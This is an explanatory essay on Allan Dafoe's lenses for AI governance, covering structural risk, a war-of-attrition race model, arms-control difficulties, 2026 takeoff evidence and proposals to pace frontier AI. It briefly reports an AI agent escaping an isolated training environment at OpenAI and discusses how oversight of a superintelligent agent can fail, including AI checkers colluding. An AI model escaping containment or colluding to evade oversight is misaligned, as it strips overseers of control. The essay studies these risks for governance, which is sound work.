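# Allan Dafoe's lenses for AI governance: superintelligence, AI ecology and general-purpose technology

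## Two texts and two sets of three lenses

AI governance is a young field of research and policy about how societies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at the University of Oxford. He is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Team* page. Before 2016 he was a professor at Yale, where, according to his Oxford Martin School biography, he studied peace among the great powers and the role of reputation and honour in causing wars.

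*AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*, a handbook chapter Dafoe wrote in May 2022, distinguishes two senses of "AI governance". In the descriptive sense, it means the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. In the normative sense, it means the aspiration that these should promote good decisions, by which he means effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. Governments supply only some of this governance, since a habit among engineers or a company's internal rule also counts if it changes what people do with AI.

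Dafoe has twice set out three ways of looking at advanced AI, and the two sets differ. His essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 September 2020, uses superintelligence, AI ecology and general-purpose technology. His opening chapter in Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024) describes AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. Summaries often attribute the essay's three lenses to the chapter. The mistake is easy to make because the titles are similar and the chapter cites the essay, though only as the basis for a list of risks.

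| Text | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Dafoe, 2020 essay | Superintelligence perspective | An AI agent with cognitive abilities vastly superior to those of humans |
| 2020 essay | AI ecology perspective | A diverse, global population of AI systems, some like agents, others like services or corporations |
| 2020 essay | General-purpose-technology perspective | AI as something like steam power, electricity or computers, able to transform society even in mundane forms |
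| Dafoe, Handbook chapter | General-purpose lens | A technology that is a valuable input to many processes and enables important complementary innovations |
| Handbook chapter | Information lens | A technology that improves how people produce, transmit, store, control or use information |
| Handbook chapter | Intelligence lens | An innovation in the ability of some entity to solve cognitive tasks |

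Only general-purpose technology appears in both sets. The 2020 perspectives are, roughly, pictures of the future: advanced AI might turn out to be a single agent far more capable than any human, many interacting systems, or an input used throughout the economy and society, as electricity is. Dafoe did not present them as rivals, and wrote that someone who fears superintelligence above all may still need the general-purpose-technology perspective to anticipate the politics and economics of the world in which such a system would emerge. The 2022 lenses are compatible in a stronger way, because the same AI product can be a general-purpose, an information and an intelligence technology, so nobody has to choose among them.

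In the chapter, Dafoe describes the later lenses as special cases of the earlier ones but admits that the nesting is imperfect, as his own examples show. Writing and the printing press were both information technologies and general-purpose technologies, but he claims this overlap only for some information technologies. He counts an abacus and a notepad as intelligence technologies, though it is hard to call either a general-purpose technology. He also places a monarch's chief adviser under the intelligence lens, while conceding that "technology" is an awkward word for a person.

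Dafoe wanted such a framework to be abstract enough to apply across policy issues, concrete enough to yield predictions, short, and close to exhaustive. He also wanted what economists call a microfoundation, an account of the mechanism that produces an effect. Many familiar claims about AI, such as that it will displace labour, speed up decisions or shift the balance of military power, describe only the effect. Each lens should also have a reference class, a group of past cases from which to draw analogies. The mechanism behind the information lens, for instance, is that information is expensive to create but cheap to copy, and its precedents include the telegraph and the printing press. Even so, he asked readers to treat the resulting claims as hypotheses.

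Dafoe does not say why the trio changed. One guess is that superintelligence does badly on the second demand, because history has no example of it. The same worry has precedents if AI is treated as an intelligence technology, since rulers have long struggled to control bureaucracies, armies and corporations that know more than they do. On this reading, which Dafoe does not state, the intelligence lens takes over the superintelligence perspective's concern with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it acts for intend. The chapter drops the ecology label but keeps the perspective in its discussion of competition among states, firms and AI systems. The change may also reflect the readership, since a handbook has a more mixed audience than the essay, which Dafoe aimed mainly at longtermists. Longtermists give great weight to humanity's distant future and worry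 most about existential risks, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

The idea of an ecology also appears in Dafoe's later work. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) considers how AI might develop after it reaches human level and lists four pathways to superintelligence: scaling up existing methods, a change of paradigm, recursive improvement, and large collectives of AI agents. In 2020 Dafoe had introduced the ecology as an alternative to imagining one or a few superintelligent agents, but in the 2026 paper a population of systems is one way superintelligence might arrive.

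### Misuse, accident and structure

In practice, the perspectives differ largely in the kinds of harm they lead people to look for. Dafoe and the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot had worked out the relevant distinction a year and a half before the essay, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, most clearly with intent to harm, as when someone fakes a video for a political smear. In an accident, the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both descriptions direct attention to the last step before the harm and to somebody who could have prevented it by being better motivated, more careful or more competent.

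For some harms, it is hard to identify anyone whose better behaviour would have prevented them. Dafoe calls this structural risk, meaning harm that arises from incentives and institutions. Such harm is often diffuse and delayed, with no obvious moment to intervene. His example in the 2020 essay is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change. Some people behaved badly in that history, but drivers, carmakers and generals mostly responded to the options and pressures they faced.

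Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a test that makes the distinction more precise. If changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same, the causes are largely structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. AI can both shape the structure and be shaped by it. It may alter the structure, for example, by helping a state track its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival can then no longer be sure that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, so even a defensively minded government comes under pressure to escalate early in a crisis. This can happen without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting.

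Existing structures also affect what people do with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the career and market pressures would have remained.

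*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats the crash as both an accident and a structural harm, because "structural" describes a way of examining any risk, not a separate category of risks. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the danger from AI is structural, but one can ask how much a given risk would shrink if somebody changed the incentives behind it. This view seems right, and it also guards against a misuse of the word. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, another forum post ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber engineers made a choice, and the pressure on them explains that choice without excusing it.

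In the 2020 essay, Dafoe connects these kinds of risk to his perspectives. He writes that most analysts who start from superintelligence think mainly of misuse and accidents, whereas the ecology perspective and especially the general-purpose-technology perspective highlight structural risk. The match is loose, because he discusses the race between developers under the superintelligence perspective, and in the chapter he calls the resulting pressure to cut corners on safety a structural risk.

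The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) now uses a similar threefold division into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks are those that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. This is close to Dafoe's idea, but it emphasises the scale of use, whereas he and Zwetsloot emphasised incentives. Crash programmes at two rival laboratories, for example, could be structurally dangerous before anyone had deployed anything widely.

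### Risk factors

Dafoe gives two reasons why someone whose main fear is extinction should also care about sprawl-like harms. First, a misaligned superintelligence would be sufficient for an existential catastrophe, but it is not necessary for one. Second, such harms can be existential risk factors, a concept he borrows from the philosopher Toby Ord for things that raise existential risk indirectly. He compares this to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy, although chemotherapy acts much closer to the disease.

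The essay gives five examples of pathways to catastrophe, or of risk factors, that the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives make easier to see: nuclear instability; shifts of power between countries and the turbulence they bring; inequality, job loss and authoritarian rule; a decline in democracies' ability to deliberate from agreed facts; and value erosion, Dafoe's term for competitors giving up things they value in order to keep up. In the chapter, Dafoe regroups the list into four clusters. He puts nuclear danger under great-power war, groups the decline in democratic deliberation with inequality and authoritarianism, keeps value erosion separate, and adds a cluster for the control and alignment of AI. He had left control and alignment out of the essay's list because he meant that list to show what people miss when they think only about superintelligence.

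The smoking comparison shows that an indirect cause can matter more than a direct one, but not that any item on the list does. Epidemiologists can estimate how many cancers smoking causes, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a more polarised electorate raises the chance of human extinction. The case for each factor has to explain how that factor would raise the risk, and some of these mechanisms are much better understood than others, such as nuclear deterrence, which has decades of theory behind it.

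### The case for a broad portfolio

The three perspectives imply different uses of money and talent. To the extent that the danger is a single system that improves itself rapidly and soon, Dafoe thought it made sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it and help them have the best possible safety expertise, culture and organisation. To the extent that the danger comes from an ecology of systems or a general-purpose technology, it may be just as large, but it is spread over many more scenarios, and so are the opportunities to reduce it. Existing institutions then matter more, and so do the social scientists and policymakers who understand them. Dafoe saw value in all three perspectives and was very unsure which dynamics would prove critical, so he concluded that the field needed a broad portfolio of work. He also wanted it to have close ties to computer science, social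 science and policymaking.

Dafoe's step from uncertainty to breadth relies on the unstated premise that returns diminish, so that the first few researchers on a problem achieve more than the next few hundred. Suppose instead that a funder thinks the three perspectives equally likely to be right, but also thinks that an extra million spent on superintelligence safety removes twice as much expected risk as a million spent anywhere else, however much has already been spent there. That funder should spend the whole budget on superintelligence safety despite the uncertainty. Diminishing returns were a reasonable assumption for a field as small and neglected as Dafoe took AI governance to be in 2020. He did see that breadth makes priorities harder to set, because a person who gives every topic some weight has to keep comparing them instead of ruling most of them out.

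Dafoe thinks research has influence in two stages. It first creates assets, and later a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state makes an important decision with their help. These assets include written answers to questions, the researchers' expertise, credibility and networks, and the junior people they train. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the research product itself. For technical AI safety, he thinks the product accounts for more of the value, but still less than half. He nevertheless advises most researchers to concentrate on good research products, much as governments award science grants on the merits of the research but justify the spending by the skills and industries that develop around it.

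Dafoe supports the estimate with an argument from history. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others foresee the need for international control. But when governments tried to negotiate such control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on technical details, espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the temperaments of a few officials. No one could have written the right plan decades ahead. It would have helped to have adaptable experts whom the people in power trusted.

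The 80% figure is Dafoe's judgement. He does not explain how he reached it, and he had some reason to favour it because he ran a research centre. Careers like Jade Leung's show that a research group can put people near important decisions. Leung, whom GovAI lists as an affiliate, helped to found and lead the organisation and is now chief technology officer of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Such careers do not show how much of the group's value comes from putting people in these positions. Dafoe also says in a footnote that written answers become more important as problems become urgent and well defined, so by his own reasoning the 80% should shrink over time.

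In the comments under the essay, one reader doubted that all this work makes up one field. Some people would be steering a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, while others would be designing policy to protect equality as AI spreads through the economy, and the reader found it more confusing to group these kinds of work than to think about them separately. Another commenter defended the common label because the problems call for overlapping expertise, such as knowledge of how states came to develop and deploy nuclear weapons, and because nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing, so specialisation could wait. The first reader replied that knowing the history of nuclear weapons helps little with understanding inequality. The other commenter largely conceded this and suggested that sub-fields would form with time. The two nearly agreed on a negative definition of AI governance as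 whatever non-technical work the risks from AI require.

The argument for waiting is stronger than the argument from shared expertise, at least for the two problems the sceptic chose. But Dafoe's essay links those problems in a way that neither commenter used. He lists relative equality, along with safety, among the things that competitors sacrifice under intense competition. A researcher who worked out how to make that competition less intense could help both the people running the crash project and the people worried about equality.

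## The superintelligence perspective: one system far beyond human ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the superintelligence perspective in his book *Superintelligence*. In the 2020 essay, Dafoe also credits the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. The argument starts from how much people use intelligence to achieve, including solving problems, producing wealth and winning wars. An agent with far more intelligence could greatly benefit people, but they might be unable to stop it if it pursued something they did not want.

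Dafoe thought this perspective most illuminating if takeoff is fast. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could be fast because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, the research produces better systems, and those speed it up further. A fast takeoff turns a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. At the ordinary rate of progress, a developer three months behind the leader can probably defend itself. If AI has made research ten times faster, those three months contain two and a half years of ordinary progress, and the leader's system might overpower everyone else's before any government reacts. In a slow takeoff, several developers would probably have comparable systems throughout, so there is less reason to focus on a single agent.

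### Safety, competition and constitution design

Dafoe identifies three problems from this perspective. Developers have to make the system safe and aligned. Somebody has to manage the competition between developers, because one who expects the winner to take everything has a strong incentive to cut corners. Whoever succeeds has to decide how to control the system and share its benefits. Dafoe calls this third problem constitution design.

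Progress on safety and progress on managing competition can substitute for each other. If developers agree to slow down, safety researchers have more time and can use slower methods. If researchers find a reliable alignment method that takes little extra effort, a race does less harm because developers gain little by skipping it. The two kinds of progress can also complement each other. Researchers who understand where competition will be most intense know which safety problems to work on first, and a technical method for verifying what a rival is training could make possible an agreement that neither side would otherwise trust.

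Constitution design remains a problem even if alignment succeeds. A system that does exactly what its developer intends is good for everyone else only if the developer means well or is accountable to someone. Dafoe says little about what such a constitution should contain. Such a constitution would probably also affect the race to build superintelligence, since a rival who can count on a share of the benefits loses less by coming second.

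Under this perspective, Dafoe recommended improving safety at the few groups likely to build such a system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to do this from inside one of those groups. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive Dario Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts responsible practices and market forces push others to copy them. He asks recruits who came because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

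Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thus draws others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practice. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the best current safety practice is badly inadequate. Amodei's recruitment story is evidence that companies copy one another, but it does not show whether the benefits of copying outweigh the harms of acceleration.

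### The intelligence lens

In the Handbook chapter, Dafoe places AI and other intelligence technologies on a spectrum. At one end are tools, such as an abacus or a dictionary, which are narrow and do nothing until somebody uses them. At the other end are systems and agents, which are more general and autonomous. Systems include the price mechanism, bureaucracy and scientific peer review. Agents behave more like coherent goal-seekers, and his examples include corporations and the general staff, the officers who plan an army's operations.

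Even tools can distort decisions. Dafoe suggests that policymakers focus too much on gross domestic product because they can measure it, and that social media companies did the same with user engagement. A system can go wrong on a larger scale, as when a market misallocates resources because polluters do not pay for the damage they cause. Agents may pursue aims of their own, in which case giving them more power makes matters worse for the people they are supposed to serve.

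Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder or a president, delegates work to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. The principal has formal authority but relies on the agent for much of its information. Dafoe gives the example of Enron, an energy company that misrepresented its finances through complex accounting and colluded with its accounting firm, Andersen. He also cites President Kennedy's struggles with the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Cuban Missile Crisis and President Obama's with military leaders over troop requests for Afghanistan.

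Advanced AI adds a further difficulty, because the agent may be far more intelligent than the principal as well as better informed. A shareholder who suspects fraud can hire an accountant who understands the books, but Dafoe points out that the principal of a superintelligent agent may not know which questions to ask or have the concepts to understand the answers.

He recommends borrowing remedies from the design of institutions, including oversight, transparency, protection for whistleblowers and representation. He also wanted social scientists to join work that AI researchers were doing almost alone. The comparison with institutions also shows where such remedies fail. Enron's outside auditor joined in the deception, and a developer who uses one AI system to check another runs a similar risk. Whistleblowing may transfer less well, because it relies on people in an organisation having separate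 consciences and careers, whereas many copies of one AI model may share the same aims.

### A model of the race

Dafoe models competition between great powers as a war of attrition, a game in which two players endure rising costs for a prize until one gives up, and both pay the cost reached at that point. In a race for powerful AI, the cost is the risk of catastrophe that both sides run by hurrying. He uses a result from auction theory that each player will pay, on average, a third of the prize's expected value.

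The standard way to derive that third is to assume each player values the prize at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and knows only its own value. The player who values the prize more holds out longer. A player with value *v* therefore wins with probability *v*, the chance that its rival's value is lower, and its expected prize is worth *v* × *v* = *v*².

Its expected profit is smaller. A slightly higher value raises a player's expected profit in proportion to its chance of winning, so adding up those chances from 0 to *v* gives a profit of *v*²/2. The player expects to pay the rest of the *v*², which is also *v*²/2. Averaged over all values from 0 to 1, this payment is 1/6, a third of the prize's average value of 1/2.

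To turn this into a probability, Dafoe imagines a leader for whom winning would be as great an improvement on the status quo as nuclear war would be a deterioration. Each percentage point of added risk then offsets one per cent of the prize's value, so giving up a third of the prize means accepting a 33% chance of nuclear war. Both players give up the same amount, so this is a single shared risk. Dafoe writes that the leader should be willing to race "up to" 33%, but in the model 33% is an average, and a player with the highest possible value for the prize expects to give up half of it.

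The 33% figure also depends on the players' uncertainty about each other. Suppose both value the prize equally, both know this, and neither has any reason to give way first. Each then chooses at random how long to hold out. Each wins half the time but loses half the prize's value on average by holding out, so neither expects to gain anything. Their combined losses equal the whole prize, which by Dafoe's conversion would mean a shared risk of 50%. Yet the same game has another equilibrium in which one player is certain that the other will never yield and concedes at once, so nobody runs any risk. The 33% is best read as an illustration that sensible leaders could accept an enormous risk, not as a forecast.

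Dafoe expects real races to be worse than the model suggests. The model assumes that both sides understand the game, but leaders may be playing it for the first time. He repeats an economists' joke that the quick way to raise $100 is to auction $10 and make every bidder pay, because some bidders will keep raising their bids to avoid losing what they have already bid. Leaders may also be overconfident or care about winning for its own sake. When a proud country's honour or a regime's survival is at stake, they stand to lose far more than the material prize by backing down.

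Rivals also have poor information about AI risk. If they cannot observe how carefully the other side tests its systems, they will find it hard to sustain norms of restraint. Dafoe adds that judgements of AI safety may depend heavily on theory, so each side can persuade itself that its own programme is safe and the other's is reckless. Each then takes more risk because it overestimates the other's recklessness.

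### Why treaties would be harder than for nuclear weapons

Instead of racing, states can make an agreement, and they have some experience of doing this for dangerous technology. According to Dafoe, the parties have to agree on which actions are too risky, find a way to observe compliance, and create incentives to comply, usually sanctions. They also face a trade-off between transparency and security, because the access an inspector needs to reassure a rival may also reveal information that helps the rival attack.

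Drawing on earlier work with Zaidi, Dafoe expects military AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Dangerous applications are harder to separate from beneficial ones, and AI has much greater civilian value, so a state that accepts limits gives up more. The skills and equipment are also more widespread, and the risks are harder to understand.

Verification is also harder for AI. A state can detect a nuclear test or a missile deployment from outside, and it can track nuclear fuel and centrifuges. For AI in cyber operations, the most tangible thing to monitor is computer hardware, which has many ordinary uses. Finally, once a nuclear power can reliably retaliate after an attack, its 300th warhead adds little, which has made restraint easier. AI may keep giving an advantage to whoever improves it next, so the prize in the race model would stay large.

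### The takeoff assumption in late 2026

Critics of the superintelligence perspective say it assumes too much about what advanced AI will be like. Dafoe replies that a misaligned superintelligence is a sufficient but not a necessary condition for catastrophe. This is a good reason to study other routes to catastrophe as well, but it doesn't show that the superintelligence route is likely. Its likelihood depends largely on takeoff, and there is now some evidence about that.

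In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its AI forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

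The main evidence Lifland and colleagues give is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had privileged access to the company. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

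There are reasons for caution. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasting model had given this acceleration a chance of under 4%, and Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why the model did so badly. When they keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate, the median arrival date is February 2027, but simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

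In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) makes the more basic objection that METR studied progress towards automating AI research, and a system that excels at AI research might still lack the data to excel in other fields. Anyone who already expected this bottleneck therefore has no reason to change their mind. He also thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration.

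Evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Decrypt reported that, as of October 2026, the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both could be true if research is getting harder and AI's help keeps progress steady, but that effect would be weaker than an intelligence explosion requires.

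AI does assist research, and it may already be speeding up progress substantially at one company, but no single developer has left the rest behind yet. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. At 1.7 times the historical rate, a three-month lead is worth about five months of ordinary progress. Progress would have to accelerate much more for the superintelligence perspective to fit best.

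### Pacing a few developers

Some of the people building these systems now want a way to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The employees wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

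Anthropic acted alone in November when it postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers anyone stealing the model would need. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects.

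Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. The delay therefore gives the rest of the world hardly any extra time to prepare, although better security and alignment could still make the next model safer even if it arrives on almost the same date.

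A waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher; about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
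| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

These are Lifland's median estimates and are highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they also use the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement adds little evidence. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

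OpenAI proposes that companies slow down together. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company reports that it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from an isolated training environment, and that the pause somewhat weakened its competitive position. Shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind in this way.

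The proposal lacks some of what Dafoe says an agreement requires. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. But Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures in reply. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system by putting more effort into that stage.

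Proposals like these also leave companies with a lot of power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and observes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. In a later essay, Amodei partly answers this by proposing legislation, including mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. But a domestic law would not bind foreign developers. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei supports coordinating with China on safety but rejects a pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

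## The ecology perspective: many AI systems interacting

The ecology perspective considers all AI systems, including weak ones, and what happens when they interact. Dafoe thought these systems, alone or together with people, could do strategically important work better than humans otherwise could, even if no single system was far more capable than the rest. Proposals to pace frontier AI development, by contrast, focus on the strongest models of a few companies.

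### Competing minds and bounded services

Dafoe illustrates the perspective with two very different scenarios. In the first, from *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson supposes that the first cheap human-level AI will be the brain emulation, or em. Engineers scan a person's brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. They can then train one em for a job and copy it a million times, so ems displace humans in most jobs.

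Hanson expects an economy of brain emulations ("ems") to double at least every month, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, whereas today's economy takes about 15 years. Monthly doubling would multiply output about 17 million times in two years. The argument for such a jump relies on two earlier ones, which are weak evidence for a third. Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) describes how growth became more than a hundred times faster when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming.

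The ems gain little from this growth. As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another copy, and the extra workers push wages down. Most ems end up with just enough income to pay for energy and rented hardware. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that all humans would quickly have to retire but would collectively be rich, which leaves open what happens to people who own nothing. Dafoe stresses that this world has no single event in which a superintelligence takes over. People lose their economic role through many separate decisions to use the cheaper worker.

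The engineer Eric Drexler describes a much milder world. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects to picturing advanced AI as a mind with its own goals, and starts from how people make and use AI. He summarizes the argument in his slides for a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). Research and development produces AI systems, which perform tasks, or in his terms provide services. Research and development itself consists of tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece. Automated research then improves the tools of research, and this loop eventually yields a service for nearly any task, including building new services. Together the services would be as capable as a general superintelligence, though each might do only one job, such as translation.

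Drexler accepts that AI could improve itself very quickly, but he doesn't think this requires a self-improving agent. He also thinks AI services would be easier to control than such an agent. Developers can give a translation system broad knowledge of the world but a narrow task, restrict the information and resources it receives, and have competing systems check one another. He concedes that the approach still carries many risks. Services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent. He thinks researchers also need to study how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

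In his retrospective *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. In a February 2025 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said he expected general systems to prevail over narrow ones, because a model that has read poetry also gets better at philosophy. He added that the best model for writing emails is often the best one for history too.

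In Hanson's scenario, competition does harm even if every em obeys the law, while Drexler offers his as a safer alternative to a single superintelligent agent. The scenarios differ largely because ems compete for their own survival, whereas services pursue goals that people set. Drexler also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines. In the Handbook chapter, Dafoe cites a reason to doubt this, which is that even US Department of Defense officials who want humans in the loop concede that they cannot have them where a response must be instant. Drexler could reply that firing back is a tactical decision, not a strategic one, but enough fast tactical decisions on both sides could start a war that neither government chose.

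### Value erosion

Competition also causes value erosion. Just as developers in a race cut corners on safety, competitors can give up anything else that people value but that reduces performance. If protecting customers' privacy makes a product slightly worse, companies that protect it lose customers to those that don't. Some leave the market, and the rest stop protecting privacy. Privacy can disappear this way even if everybody involved would have preferred to keep it.

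Dafoe also gives the example of competitive markets, which a country might sacrifice at home to gain an advantage abroad. He cites talking points that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before Congress, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Dafoe fears that in the long run such contests could favour countries, organisations or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values.

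In the comments on the 2020 essay, one reader objected that competition often improves safety, because buyers of cars and baby products will pay for it. When another reader pointed out how long carmakers took to fit seat belts, the first replied that only 2% of Ford's customers had bought them as a $27 option. The first reader blamed externalities, the harms that an action causes to others, and argued that AI safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers.

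Dafoe replied that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, more than the customer's. He suggested defining safety as whatever is left after setting aside the safety that helps a competitor win. Competitors provide the safety that buyers notice and reward, and neglect the rest. He added that contests waste resources even when the competitors bear all the costs themselves.

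Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If they spend *x* and *y*, the first expects to gain 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. It keeps raising its spending until one more unit adds only one unit of expected prize, which happens when 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so each spends 25. Each then wins half the time, as it would if both had spent the same token amount, but together they have spent 50, half the value of the prize. The 25 could stand for money, or for privacy or months of safety testing given up.

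Dafoe defines competitive pressure as the slope in this calculation, or how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning. The slope is flat in a lottery and when one side is too far ahead to catch. It can be steep when rivals are nearly even.

He concedes in reply that harm to outsiders can make a race much worse, and he also counts each rival's effort as an externality, since it lowers the other's chance of winning. The remaining dispute is about how much of that effort is wasted. In a consumer market, much of it goes into better products, which benefit buyers, whereas in an arms race it mostly determines who wins. The argument for value erosion is therefore stronger for rival militaries than for carmakers.

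Another objection is that centuries of technological and military competition have left people better off. Dafoe answers in the chapter that life did not obviously improve after some earlier revolutions, such as the adoption of farming. He suggests that people gained from industrialisation because machines made their labour more productive, and because states needed educated, free and supportive citizens to be rich and powerful. AI could end that trend if it replaces labour more than it complements it and lets governments manage without their citizens' support. That possibility is enough to rebut the claim that past gains guarantee a good outcome, though it does not show that the trend will end.

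Dafoe thinks people may find value erosion easier to observe and manage than a sudden catastrophe because it is gradual. But for the same reason, they may not pay attention until bad values are entrenched.

### Why alignment is not enough

In his essay, Dafoe recommends broad collaboration for both the ecology and general-purpose technology perspectives, but proposes nothing specific to the ecology perspective. His later work includes two priorities that fit this perspective, coordination between powerful actors and AI that is skilled at cooperation, although the connection is an inference. The detailed rules for how AI systems should deal with one another come mainly from other researchers.

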